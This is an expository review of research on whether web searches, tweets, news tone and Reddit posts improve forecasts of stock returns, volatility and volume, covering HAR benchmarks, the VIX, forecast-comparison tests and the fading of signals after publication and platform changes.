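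A proper out-of-sample test of market returns needs a longer history, and the best recent examples use news instead of searches or tweets. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) uses measures of good and bad news that ChatGPT-3.5 extracted from the *Wall Street Journal*. It fits the first model on data from January 1996 to December 2005, then uses an expanding window to forecast each month's return until December 2022. The benchmark is the average past return, which assumes that returns are unpredictable. The paper evaluates the forecasts with the out-of-sample R-squared and the Clark-West test. Good news predicted returns, and bad news did not.

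The design is sound, except that ChatGPT-3.5's training data, which run into 2021, may have leaked information into the test. Only about the last 15 months of the test avoid this risk.

The test's length also limits what it can detect. Suppose a predictor has a true out-of-sample R-squared of 0.5% a month, a correlation of about 0.07. Over the 204 months of this test, its expected t-statistic is about 1.0, and it would pass a one-sided 5% test only about a quarter of the time. An R-squared that small can still be worth having. Campbell and Thompson (2008) show that an investor who adjusts their holdings to such a forecast raises their average return above the risk-free rate by a proportion of

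[R²/(1 − R²)] × [(1 + S²)/S²]

where S is the market's monthly Sharpe ratio. With an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4, S² is 0.0133, and the gain is about 38% before costs. A forecast of the index could therefore be valuable and still fail a test of 17 years, which is more than twice as long as the period in which "debt" earned its 326%.

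## Forecasting volatility and trading volume

Volatility and trading volume are much easier to forecast than returns because both stay high for weeks after a shock. Searches and tweets can therefore add less to these forecasts. Many people look up the Dow after it has moved, and a model that includes recent volatility already accounts for that move.

### The HAR model

The standard benchmark for daily volatility is the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which Fulvio Corsi published in 2009. It forecasts tomorrow's volatility from the averages of the last day, week and month:

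log RV(t) = c + b₁D(t−1) + b₂W(t−1) + b₃M(t−1) + error

RV is realised volatility, D(t−1) is the logarithm of yesterday's value, and W(t−1) and M(t−1) are the average logarithms over the last 5 and 22 trading days. Corsi reasoned that some traders act daily, some weekly and some monthly, and that each group adds to volatility on its own timescale. The model uses a month of past volatility but has only three slopes to estimate, compared with 22 in an autoregressive model with 22 lags.

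Suppose the daily, weekly and monthly slopes are 0.47, 0.21 and 0.20, close to the averages that Halousková and Lyócsa estimate for 404 US stocks. If volatility doubles for one day after a steady month, the next day's forecast rises by about 44%, nearly all of it through the daily term. If volatility then returns to normal, the following forecast is only 4% above its original level. If volatility instead stays doubled for the whole month, the forecast is 84% above its original level.

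Researchers test search data by adding the term g × log S(t−1), where S is search volume. When Halousková and Lyócsa add four measures of attention to the HAR model, the average slope on Google searches is 0.19 for realised variance. With past volatility unchanged, a doubling of searches is therefore associated with about 14% more variance, or 7% more volatility.

Converting a forecast from logarithms back to the original scale gives the median, which lies below the average because volatility is sometimes extreme. For Halousková and Lyócsa's stocks, the variance of the log errors is about 0.31, so uncorrected variance forecasts would be about 14% too low on average. Halousková and Lyócsa correct for this. Dimpfl and Jank don't, but they forecast volatility, the square root of variance, and the same errors would make those forecasts only 4% too low. Either choice is defensible if the benchmark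 and the extended model get the same treatment.

### Trading volume

*Web search queries can predict stock market volumes* (Bordino et al., 2012) compares daily Yahoo searches for the companies in the NASDAQ-100 index with the number of shares traded. The two rose and fell together, and in many cases searches peaked a day or more before trading did. The evidence consists of lagged correlations and Granger tests, which don't measure how much search data would reduce the error of a volume forecast.

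Someone who looks up one company may be about to buy its shares, but this is less likely for someone who looks up the Dow. Basistha, Kurov and Wolfe (2019), in *Volatility Forecasting*, tested the link between searches and trading volume for whole markets, using weekly data from 2004 to 2015. Searches for "dow" had a correlation of only 0.14 with trading in the Dow's stocks. Once their model included past volume, returns and volatility, searches did not help predict the Dow's volume (p = 0.40), although volume strongly predicted searches. For the S&P 500, searches did help (p = 0.01).

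The Dow result changed when implied volatility, the volatility that option prices imply and the VIX measures, was added. The p-value for searches fell to 0.02. All of these tests are in-sample, and a result that depends this much on one other variable is weak support for a forecast. This is consistent with the out-of-sample results of Mao and colleagues, whose errors in forecasting volume shrank slightly in their weekly test and grew in their daily one.

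### Searches for the Dow and its volatility

Dimpfl and Jank's 2011 working paper, published in a journal in 2016, is the main study of web searches and the Dow's volatility. They used daily data from July 2006 to June 2011 for the Dow and the main British, French and German indices, and measured attention by searches for each index's short name in its home country. They first fitted their models on 500 trading days, up to June 2008, then added one day at a time, so the test covers July 2008 to June 2011.

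The table, calculated from their results, shows how much search data reduced the forecast error for the Dow. The first three rows use mean squared error, and the last uses QLIKE, which depends on the ratio of actual to forecast volatility.

| Benchmark | 1 day ahead | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 1 lag | 6.6% | 29.3% | 31.3% |
| Autoregressive, 3 lags | 4.0% | 13.2% | 21.0% |
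| HAR | 1.4% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| HAR (QLIKE) | 3.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |

The gain from adding search data shrinks as the benchmark improves. Searches cut the two-week forecast error by almost a third when the benchmark has one lag, and by about a fifteenth when it is the HAR model. The HAR model without searches also beat both simpler models with searches at every horizon. A large gain over a one-lag model may therefore mostly reflect that the effect of past volatility fades too quickly in that model.

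The gains grow with the forecast horizon because searches, like volatility, are persistent. To forecast volatility two weeks ahead, Dimpfl and Jank also forecast searches, using past searches and volatility, so a burst of searches keeps the volatility forecast high for some time. Adding searches to the HAR model cut its one-day squared error by about 5% in the three European markets, more than for the Dow.

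They then kept a running total of the daily differences in squared error to see when searches had helped. The two models' forecasts were almost the same in July and August 2008. The gain jumped in October, when the HAR model often forecast too little volatility and took longer to adjust, but the Dow's gain partly reversed before the crisis was over.

A rough calculation shows that the gain from adding searches to the HAR model could depend on a few days. For one-day forecasts of the Dow, the gain summed over three years is about 0.00023 in squared volatility. On 10 October 2008 the Dow's realised volatility was about 9.6%. If the HAR model had forecast 5% for that day and the model with searches 5.25%, that difference alone would have produced the whole three-year gain. Dimpfl and Jank report no test of whether the out-of-sample differences could be due to chance.

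Timing may also have improved the search-based forecasts, because a daily Google value includes evening searches about news that moves prices the next morning. At the time, Google published its data a day late.

### Tweets, news and single stocks

Audrino, Sigrist and Ballinari (2020), in *The impact of sentiment and attention measures on stock market volatility*, combined company-level data from social media, news, page views and Google searches with many economic and financial predictors, and used a penalised regression to select among them. The most useful were two measures of attention: Google searches for general terms such as "stock market" and the number of StockTwits messages about a company. The improvement in the forecasts was statistically significant but economically small.

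*The Twitter myth revisited* (Behrendt and Schmidt, 2018) related five-minute price moves in the 30 Dow stocks to the number and tone of tweets about each company. Some of the links were statistically significant but too small to matter, since even a trivial effect can pass a significance test with so many observations. Adding Twitter data did not improve out-of-sample forecasts.

Halousková and Lyócsa report much larger gains. They collected over 2 million tweets, newspaper articles, Google searches and Wikipedia page views about the stock market in general and about ten scheduled economic announcements, such as US interest-rate decisions and employment figures. FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, scored the tone of the tweets and articles.

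This gave 96 candidate variables, far too many for one regression. Their best method, complete subset regression, fits every model that contains yesterday's and last week's volatility plus two other variables, which is 435 models if there are 30 candidates. It keeps the group of models with the best recent forecasts and averages their forecasts. The table shows the average reduction in squared error relative to the HAR model across the 404 stocks, for one-day forecasts from early 2016 to early 2021. Positive numbers are improvements.

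| Model | All days | Most volatile 10% of days | Other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR plus tone of stock-market tweets and news | +8.6% | +9.9% | +0.9% |
| Subset regression, tone | +12.7% | +15.0% | −1.4% |
| Subset regression, attention | +8.1% | +9.6% | −2.2% |
| HAR plus stock-market attention | −5.9% | −6.3% | −4.6% |
| Subset regression, no online data | −0.1% | −0.6% | +1.5% |

The best model's average gain is 14.99% on the most volatile 10% of days. On the other 90%, it is slightly worse than the HAR model and beats it for only 28% of the stocks. The subset regression without online data does better on those days.

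The figure for all days is close to the figure for volatile days because squared error is concentrated on volatile days. The best model's figures in the three columns are consistent only if the most volatile 10% of days produced about 86% of the HAR model's squared error. The test period includes the crash of March 2020, when nearly all 404 stocks became volatile together, so the best model's success on 99% of the stocks is much weaker evidence than the same result for 404 independent stocks would be.

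Halousková and Lyócsa selected the volatile days using outcomes that nobody could have known in advance. Almost any forecast made beforehand is too low on days selected this way. Raising every HAR forecast by a fifth would therefore look like an improvement on those days without adding any information, but it would make forecasts worse on ordinary days. Their model's gain over all days is too large for this to be the whole explanation, but a forecaster could not count on the 14.99% gain on volatile days.

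The gains nearly disappear under other error measures. With QLIKE, the best average improvement was 1.04%, from the HAR model with stock-market attention added, which had been among the worst under squared error. With mean absolute error, the best models gained between 1.6% and 2.6%. In a pairwise test, the HAR model was significantly worse than the best sentiment model for only about 24% of the stocks.

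However, the paper's table shows that a random forest, which averages many decision trees, gained 4.62% from attention data on ordinary days, although the text gives a loss of 0.99%. The gain seems more likely to be correct, because the same table shows the model beating HAR for 70% of the stocks on those days. If so, attention data may contain a little information in calm markets that linear models miss.

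How tone was scored mattered much more here than it did for forecasts of returns. Adding tone to the simple HAR model improved its forecasts for 98.5% of the stocks when FinBERT scored the text, but for only 31% with the word list VADER. The subset regressions were far less sensitive to this choice, with success rates of 95% to 99% across three scoring methods.

Adding announcement dates to the HAR model raised the share of variation it explained in-sample from 57.1% to 57.7%, but increased the out-of-sample squared error by 9.4%. Interest-rate decisions were the most useful economic topic, though general interest in the stock market on Google and Twitter was more useful than any single topic.

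### Do searches add anything to the VIX?

Neither Dimpfl and Jank nor Halousková and Lyócsa include implied volatility in their benchmarks. The VIX, a measure of implied volatility, is free and reflects the expectations of option traders, who have money at stake, so a forecaster needs to know whether adding search data improves a model that already includes it.

Basistha and colleagues ran this test in six markets. They forecast weekly realised volatility. They measured implied volatility with the VIX for the S&P 500, a matching index for the Dow, and option prices for two currencies, gold and crude oil. The search terms were "s&p", "dow", "euro", "canadian", "gold" and "oil", and only searches in Google's finance categories were counted.

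The in-sample benchmark included past volatility, returns and trading volume, first without implied volatility and then with it. The out-of-sample benchmark included only two weeks of past volatility at first, and then two weeks of implied volatility as well. The out-of-sample test was repeated with many starting windows and the errors were averaged, so that the result would not depend on a single choice of window. The table gives the change in mean squared error, where a negative number is an improvement.

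| Market | In-sample: searches added, no implied volatility | In-sample: searches added to implied volatility | Out-of-sample: implied volatility added | Out-of-sample: searches added to implied volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1% | −1% | −30% | −1% |
| Dow | −3% | 0% | −29% | +1% |
| Euro | −3% | 0% | −37% | +1% |
| Canadian dollar | −2% | −1% | −29% | −1% |
| Gold | −4% | −2% | −21% | −1% |
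| Crude oil | −7% | −5% | −15% | −7% |

Adding implied volatility to the model cut the error in forecasting the Dow's volatility by 29%, and then adding searches raised the error by 1%. In-sample tests showed the same pattern. Searches for the Dow helped to predict its volatility when the model left out implied volatility (p below 0.01), but were not a significant predictor once it was included (p = 0.61).

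Crude oil is the clear exception, because searches still cut its forecast error by 7%, a statistically significant gain. Searches also passed the out-of-sample test for gold and the Canadian dollar, but with gains of about 1%. That test, like the Clark-West test, is designed to detect any information in the extra variable, so its result can be significant even when the forecast barely improves.

Searches add little to the VIX because both seem to respond to the same worries, which searches measure with more noise. Basistha and colleagues split the unexpected weekly changes in implied volatility and in searches into a shared part and a part specific to each. Depending on the market, the shared part accounted for 9% to 23% of the variation in the following week's volatility, the part specific to implied volatility for 5% to 20%, and the part specific to searches for at most 2%. *Google search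 trends and stock markets* (Szczygielski, Charteris and colleagues, 2023) supports this explanation. Changes in its index of searches related to the stock market, built using data from 77 national markets, moved mainly with measures of market uncertainty.

Chronopoulos, Papadimitriou and Vlastakis (2017) give the strongest reply in *Information demand and stock return predictability*. In daily S&P 500 data from 2004 to 2016, they found that changes in searches for "s&p 500" remained significant in-sample after they added the VIX to their models. They also report that an extended model with the VIX did not forecast better than one with searches.

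Their benchmarks were GARCH models, which infer volatility from past daily returns and ignore price moves within the day. Basistha and colleagues found that GARCH volatility estimates fitted realised volatility 7% to 15% less well than a simple autoregressive model of realised volatility did. A weaker benchmark leaves more room for search data to improve the forecast. But the daily frequency could also matter, because a burst of attention may raise volatility for a day or two and disappear from a weekly average. Comparing daily HAR models that include the VIX, with and without searches, would answer the question for the Dow better than either study does.

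### Auditing a gain: Reddit posts

Zheng (2026), in *More Mentions, Less Information?*, shows how to trace the source of an apparent gain. Zheng used posts from 2012 to 2022 on WallStreetBets, the Reddit forum behind the GameStop surge. They cover 202,145 stock-days, counting one for each day a stock was mentioned. The language model Llama 3.1 converted each post into 4,096 numbers representing its content, and a regression used their daily averages to forecast the next day's volatility. Zheng fitted each forecasting model on two years of data, tuned it on the third and tested it on the fourth, so the test years run from 2015 to 2022.

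A forecast based only on the text of forum posts had an out-of-sample R-squared of 0.13, but the text helped mostly by revealing which company each row referred to. When Zheng replaced every ticker symbol with the word "TICKER", the R-squared fell to about zero. Zheng also built a forecast that used only the company's identity. Its R-squared was 0.32 for companies that had appeared in the training data, which made up about three-quarters of the test set. Identity is informative because some kinds of company are volatile much more often than others. Small biotech companies, for example, are volatile on most days and large food companies on few.

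Zheng next randomly reassigned the posts to different days within each company and year, so that posts about Tesla from March might be paired with Tesla's volatility in August. If the forecast depended on what people wrote that day, its R-squared should have fallen sharply. Over 1,000 shuffles, the text kept 89% of its R-squared.

The posts still add some information to the HAR model, which already contains each company's recent volatility and so doesn't need the company's name. Adding the text cut squared error by 1.22% (95% interval 0.94% to 1.49%), which reduces the typical size of an error by about 0.6%. The gain remained after masking ticker symbols and controlling for the company, but disappeared when Zheng shuffled the days, so it does come from what people wrote on the day.

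The gain was also confined to 2015–2019, when it was 1.72%. In 2020–2022 it was 0.10%, which is not distinguishable from zero. Zheng chose where to split the years after seeing the yearly results, which makes the contrast look somewhat sharper, but the gain was significant in each of the five earlier years. Over the same period, the number of stocks mentioned on the forum each day rose from about 56 to about 173.

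Including posts from evenings and weekends increased the number of stock-days by 48%, but the text made forecasts worse on those extra days. The number of posts, the simplest measure of attention, did not consistently improve the HAR model.

Two doubts remain about the 1.22%. Llama's training data extend past 2022, so they may include the outcomes of some of these stories. A post can also help predict tomorrow's volatility just by reporting today's earnings, and Zheng's benchmark leaves out implied volatility, which would probably reflect the same news.

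Most of the audit also applies to the Dow. A single index has no company names to reveal, but search values can similarly reveal the period, since searches and volatility were both high throughout late 2008. A forecaster can test for this by shuffling the search values within each quarter and refitting the models. If the gain remains, it came from knowing that the quarter was turbulent, which the HAR model's monthly average or the VIX could have supplied.

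### What a volatility forecast says about direction

A volatility forecast also contains a little information about whether the market will rise. Christoffersen and Diebold (2006) showed why. If returns follow a bell curve with mean μ and volatility σ, the chance of a rise is

P(rise) = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. With a positive mean, the curve is centred slightly above zero. When it is narrow, that small shift puts noticeably more than half of it above zero. When it is wide, the shift hardly matters. The table uses a mean daily return of 0.04%.

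| Daily volatility | μ/σ | Chance of a rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.080 | 53.2% |
| 1% | 0.040 | 51.6% |
| 2% | 0.020 | 50.8% |
| 3% | 0.013 | 50.5% |

The chance of a rise never falls below 50%, so a forecaster who uses the formula to call the direction will say "up" every day and have the same directional accuracy as the benchmark that always forecasts a rise. Volatility could still help an investor decide how much to hold. The formula also assumes a constant mean. If investors demand higher returns in turbulent times, so that μ rises in proportion to σ, the chance of a rise doesn't change.

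Search data improve volatility forecasts mainly in turbulent markets, but the chance of a rise varies most with volatility in calm ones. For example, if search data correctly raise a volatility forecast from 2.5% to 3%, the chance of a rise falls from 50.6% to 50.5%.

Chronopoulos and colleagues nevertheless report that searches predict the sign of the S&P 500's daily return. They used Christoffersen and Diebold's framework to turn volatility forecasts from a GARCH-type model with search data into probabilities of a rise. They judged these by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a rise, 0 for a fall). Their forecasts scored 2.6% better than a forecast based only on the past share of rising days.

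A 2.6% improvement in the Brier score is far more than the formula can produce with a constant mean. Suppose volatility were 0.5% on half of all days and 3% on the other half, a much wider split than in reality, and the forecaster knew which was coming. The score would improve by only 0.07%. The model also lets the expected return depend on the previous day's return, which could add about 0.6% given the autocorrelation of −0.10 in the paper's data. To reach 2.6%, the forecast probabilities would have to differ from their average by about 8 percentage points on a typical day, for example 60% on half of the days and 44% on the others.

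Chronopoulos and colleagues attribute the result to volatility because searches did not predict the return in-sample, but the arithmetic makes that explanation hard to accept. Evening searches may explain part of the excess, since they can reflect news that moves the next day's prices.

The profits are also small. From 2005 to 2016, a strategy that moved between the index and Treasury bills had a Sharpe ratio of 0.324 after costs, against 0.317 for holding the index throughout. At the index's volatility of 19.5%, the difference is worth about 0.14 percentage points a year. The study reports that this advantage is statistically significant by White's Reality Check. But a difference this small would be detectable in 12 years only if the strategy's yearly return stayed within about 0.3 percentage points of the index's, and sitting out one ordinary day a year would be enough to exceed that limit.

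## Why gains shrink in calm markets and on later data

Most of the measured gains came from a few turbulent weeks. In Dimpfl and Jank's data, searches improved forecasts mainly in October 2008, and Halousková and Lyócsa's best model did slightly worse than the HAR model on nine days out of ten. Anyone who adopts such a model will use it mostly in calm markets, and always on data from after the study.

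### What searches can add in a quiet month

If the VIX stays between 12 and 14 for a month, a forecast of 13 every day never misses by more than a point, so even a perfect search signal could reduce the error by at most a point. People still look up the Dow in such a month, but they may be checking on their pension or doing homework, and the number of people searching has little to do with the next day's trading.

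The gain also shrinks for an arithmetical reason. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, shows that the benefit of a predictor can change over time even if its slope stays the same, because the benefit also depends on how much the predictor moves. Google's noise adds to the problem. Let β be the slope on log searches, s the standard deviation of the part of searches that the benchmark cannot already predict, and v the standard deviation of the sampling and rounding noise. A model without searches adds β²s² to its average squared error by ignoring them. A model with searches adds β²v² instead, because it reacts to the noise as if it were real. The gain from searches is therefore

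β²(s² − v²)

Halousková and Lyócsa estimate an average slope of β = 0.19. With that slope and noise of 5% (v = 0.05), s might be 0.5 in a crisis, which gives a gain of 0.0089, or about 2.9% of the squared error in their log forecasts. In a quiet month, s might be only 0.05, which gives no gain. If s is 0.03, adding searches makes the forecast slightly worse.

With s = 0.05 and 1,000 days of data, fitting a smaller slope to calm periods alone would still raise the squared error. The best slope is half as large and would cut the error by about 0.015%, but estimating one extra coefficient would raise it by about 0.1%.

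### One week that supplies the whole gain

In this invented example, two models forecast the VIX one week ahead for 20 weeks. The market is calm except in week 12, when the VIX jumps. The misses are in VIX points, and a positive difference means the extended model's miss was smaller.

| Week | Benchmark's miss | Extended model's miss | Difference in squared error | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
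| 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.09 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.28 | +0.12 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.28 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.15 | −0.31 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | +0.29 | −0.02 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | −0.23 | −0.25 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.16 | −0.41 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.07 | −0.34 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.21 | −0.55 |
| 12 | 9.0 | 7.0 | +32.00 | +31.45 |
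| 13 | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.84 | +30.61 |
| 14 | 1.6 | 1.5 | +0.31 | +30.92 |
| 15 | 1.3 | 1.2 | +0.25 | +31.17 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.21 | +30.96 |
| 17 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.32 | +30.64 |
| 18 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.15 | +30.79 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.11 | +30.68 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.11 | +30.79 |

Over the 20 weeks, the extended model's squared error was 31% lower than the benchmark's. Week 12 alone lowered it by 32.00, more than the total reduction of 30.79. Without that week, the extended model's squared error was 6% higher than the benchmark's. The extended model's forecast was closer in nine weeks and the benchmark's in ten, with one tie.

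A plot of the running total shows this clearly. The line stays near zero for 11 weeks, jumps to 31 and then stays flat, whereas a steady advantage would make it climb by about 1.5 a week. The slope matters more than the final height, because the height can depend on a single week long ago. If the line climbs for years and then goes flat, the gain has ended, even if the average over the whole period still looks good.

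The Diebold-Mariano statistic for these forecasts is 0.98. As in the ten-day VIX example, the gain comes from a single jump, and in that case the statistic stays close to 1 however large the jump is. A study that reports a large gain with a statistic near 1 may therefore owe that gain to a single week. Squared error also exaggerates the effect of jumps in volatility, so a second plot using QLIKE would be useful.

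### Tests for a gain that comes and goes

People see patterns in plots of pure noise, so a change in slope needs a test. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed the fluctuation test, whose null hypothesis is that the two models were equally accurate throughout. The steps are:

1. Calculate the difference in loss for every forecast, as for the running plot.
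2. Choose a window, such as 30% of the test period, and average the differences within it.
3. Multiply the average by the square root of the window's length, and divide by the standard deviation of the differences over the whole test. Forecasts of more than one period ahead also need an allowance for autocorrelation.
4. Move the window forward by one period and repeat until it reaches the end.
5. Plot the results between two boundary lines. If the curve crosses either line, reject the null hypothesis.

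With a window of 30%, the 5% boundaries are about ±3.0, compared with ±1.96 for an ordinary test. They are wider because the researcher is looking for the most striking window. Testing just three separate windows at ±1.96 would give at least one false alarm 14% of the time. In the 20-week example, the highest value with a six-week window is 1.8, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis.

The fluctuation test suits gradual changes. For a single abrupt switch, Giacomini and Rossi propose the one-time reversal test. The researcher splits the test period at each possible date, tests whether the average difference is zero on both sides, and keeps the largest statistic. The critical values account for the search over dates. For models already in use, *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2007) provides a sequential test that compares two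 models as new data arrive. Krueger's R function *Fluctuation Test* takes the two series of losses and returns the path of the statistic with its critical values.

The standard Diebold-Mariano test can miss a real average difference in forecast accuracy when the expected difference in loss varies over time. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that the test's false-alarm rate then falls towards zero in long samples, and its power can fall too.

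Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Rossi gives the example of the US Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts, which were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980. A standard test over the whole period does not detect bias (p = 0.81), but a version that uses moving windows does. For US stock returns, Rossi finds what Timmermann (2008) called pockets of predictability. Several economic predictors beat a random-walk benchmark for a while. The spread between yields on riskier and safer corporate bonds, for example, did so mostly in the 1950s. In the same yearly data, none of these predictors beat the average past return.

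### Knowing the state in advance

A gain that appears only in turbulent markets is useful only if the forecaster can recognise turbulence before making the forecast. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. For that whole year, forecasters could not have followed a rule to use Twitter data only in recessions.

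Choosing how to split the results after seeing them is also a form of data snooping. A researcher can call the market turbulent when the VIX is above 20, 25 or 30, or divide the sample at 2019 or 2020, and report the split with the clearest contrast. Researchers can avoid this by using only information from before each forecast, such as the previous day's VIX, and fixing the threshold before looking at the errors.

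Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, provide a test for this situation. The null hypothesis is that nothing the forecaster knows today helps to predict which model will be more accurate tomorrow. For one-day forecasts, the steps are:

1. Fit both models on a rolling window of fixed length, and record each day's difference in loss.
2. Choose test variables that the forecaster knows when making the forecast. These usually include the constant 1, along with something like today's VIX.
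3. Multiply each test variable by the next day's difference in loss.
4. Regress a column of ones on these products, without an intercept, and multiply the uncentred R-squared by the number of forecasts.
5. Compare the result with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom per test variable. With two variables, the 5% threshold is 5.99.

With 500 forecasts and two variables, an R-squared of 1.2% is enough to reject. Giacomini and White then suggest regressing the difference in loss on the test variables to choose the next forecast. Suppose the fitted equation is

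expected gain from searches = −0.9 + 0.05 × VIX

The forecaster would use searches when the VIX is above 18 and the benchmark when it is below. This threshold comes from the test data, so the switching rule needs its own test on later days.

The test may miss a gain that depends on a variable the researcher left out, and adding irrelevant variables weakens the test. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* also argues that the test's null hypothesis cannot hold when researchers fit their models on rolling windows, which the test requires. If so, a rejection is weak evidence that the VIX predicts the gain, and the switching rule's performance on later days is a better guide.

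### A century of newspaper columns

Newspaper records go back much further than Google search data. *Sentiment during recessions* (García, 2013) counted positive and negative words in two daily *New York Times* columns on the stock market from 1905 to 2005, and measured pessimism as the share of negative words minus the share of positive ones. In recessions, a rise of one standard deviation in pessimism was followed by a Dow return 0.12 percentage points lower the next day, compared with 0.035 points lower in expansions.

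The Dow is also more volatile in recessions, with a daily standard deviation of 1.41% against 0.94% in expansions. Measured in those standard deviations, the effect is 0.085 in recessions and 0.037 in expansions, which corresponds to about 0.7% and 0.14% of the variation in returns. When García divided each return by an estimate of that day's volatility, the effects of both positive and negative words were still more than twice as large in recessions, so higher volatility explains only part of the difference. García's explanation draws on psychology experiments, which suggest that anxious people are more receptive to advice, including bad advice.

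This is good independent evidence that sentiment matters more in bad times, because it comes from a different kind of text and includes 20 recessions. Pessimism came before lower returns in 18 of them. If the direction were a coin toss, pessimism would come before lower returns in 18 or more of 20 recessions about 0.02% of the time. Google Trends data for 2004 to 2021 cover only two US recessions, and the same pattern in both would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

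However, the regressions are in-sample and concern returns, whereas the crisis gains from search data were in forecasting volatility. García also found that trading was heavier after both unusually optimistic and unusually pessimistic columns, so the tone of news may help forecast volume too. A student thesis, *The Effect of Media Emotions on Asset Prices* (Duivenvoorden, 2016), added the *Wall Street Journal* and extended the period to 1890–2015, but found only partial evidence of a stronger effect in recessions.

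Nobody could have traded on the full difference, because García used the official recession dates, which economists assigned afterwards in nearly every case. Investors in 1930 or 1974 knew that times were bad, but a trader would have needed a rule for deciding when the bad times had begun and ended, and García did not test one.

### Turbulence doesn't always help

Some gains have disappeared in turbulent years. Zheng's gain from Reddit posts, for example, vanished in 2020–2022, which included the pandemic crash and the GameStop surge. Mao and colleagues suggested that turbulence explained both their success in August 2011 and their weak daily results the following month.

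Searches and posts vary more in turbulent markets, so they could improve forecasts more, but turbulence also makes the target harder to forecast and can change what the posts mean. A jump in searches for "Dow" during a banking crisis may show that small investors are starting to panic, while a similar jump in posts during a meme-stock craze may come from people who enjoy the excitement. A slope estimated in one crisis therefore may not apply in the next.

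The choice of error measure explains some of the disagreement, since Halousková and Lyócsa's large gains nearly disappeared under QLIKE. The evidence that online data help is still stronger for crises than for calm markets. But the crisis evidence comes from a few episodes, mainly the autumn of 2008, August 2011 and March 2020, so the sample of crises is small even when a study has thousands of daily observations.

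### What happens after publication

Returns from trading on a published signal usually fall. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 company characteristics that researchers had used to predict which stocks would do better. For each one, they measured the return from buying the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and selling the worst fifth. The average strategy earned 0.58% a month in the original samples. Compared with that, returns were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

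The 26% fall is an upper limit on the effect of luck and data mining in the original studies, since some traders probably knew of the results before publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 points to investors who read the research and traded on it. Trading volume and short selling in the relevant stocks rose after publication, which supports this explanation. Returns fell most for strategies that had the highest returns in the original study and for those in stocks that are cheap to trade.

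Shares in the Dow are among the cheapest in the world to trade, so a signal for the index should fade at least as fast as the signals McLean and Pontiff studied. However, they did not study forecasts of a whole market, and their original samples averaged 27 years. The profits from "debt" came from seven years of data and the best of 98 words, so luck probably accounts for a much larger share of them. These profits also stopped two years before the "debt" study came out, so trading by its readers cannot have ended them.

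Publication should weaken volatility forecasts less, because trading on them changes the VIX and not volatility itself. The forecasts could still improve on a HAR model but no longer improve on a benchmark that includes the VIX.

### New users after GameStop

In January 2021, users of the Reddit forum WallStreetBets helped drive up GameStop's share price, causing a short squeeze in which investors who had bet against the company were forced to buy shares at a loss. *Place Your Bets?* (Bradley, Hanousek and colleagues, 2024) studied the forum's "due diligence" reports, in which users argue for buying or selling a stock. The reports' recommendations predicted returns and news about companies' cash flows before the squeeze, but predicted neither afterwards.

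Alpha Architect, an investment firm that summarised an earlier version of the study, puts the effect before the squeeze at 5.17% over the following month. Without GameStop and AMC it was 2.33%, so those two stocks accounted for more than half of it. According to Such Science's *New study finds Wallstreetbets tips have declined in predictive value since 2021*, the sample had 5,050 reports from July 2018 to June 2021. It therefore covers only about six months after the squeeze, which is too short to show that the signal has permanently disappeared.

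Bradley and colleagues found that the share of reports about price pressure or attention-grabbing stocks rose sharply after the squeeze, and that the loss of predictive power came mainly from those reports. The forum's membership had also grown about tenfold.

The same thing happened on other platforms. *The Social Signal* (Cookson, Lu and colleagues, 2023) followed posts about 1,500 companies on Twitter, StockTwits and Seeking Alpha, a site for longer investment articles. In the 11 months before January 2021, a rise of one standard deviation in sentiment was followed by a return 0.111 percentage points higher the next day. In the 11 months after, the effect was 0.125 points lower, so it disappeared. On StockTwits, sentiment lost its predictive value among users who had joined since January 2020 but kept it among those who had joined earlier.

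A forecaster could score only the posts of established users. That filter is legitimate if it uses each account's joining date, but Cookson and colleagues chose the 2020 cut-off in hindsight, so it needs testing on later data.

### Changes to the platforms

A change in a platform's rules can also alter a signal. On 8 May 2019, StockTwits raised its limit on posts from 140 characters to 1,000. Cookson and colleagues found that the next-day effect of sentiment there rose from about 0.03 to 0.10 percentage points over the following year, with no change on Twitter or Seeking Alpha. The increase came from long posts, which more experienced users wrote more often. A model estimated on data from before the change would have given the newer posts too little weight.

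Twitter has changed far more than that. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and renamed the service X in July 2023. The company began selling verification badges, made subscribers' posts more prominent and let subscribers write much longer posts. The main Twitter studies of the Dow all use posts from before the sale, so the slopes they estimated may no longer apply to X.

If a platform changes or closes, attention data is easier to replace than sentiment data. Cookson and colleagues found that a single common factor explained 67% of the variation in attention across the three platforms, but only 39% of the variation in sentiment. It would explain 33% if the three series were unrelated. A count of StockTwits posts could therefore replace a count of tweets after some rescaling, but one platform's bullishness is a poor substitute for another's.

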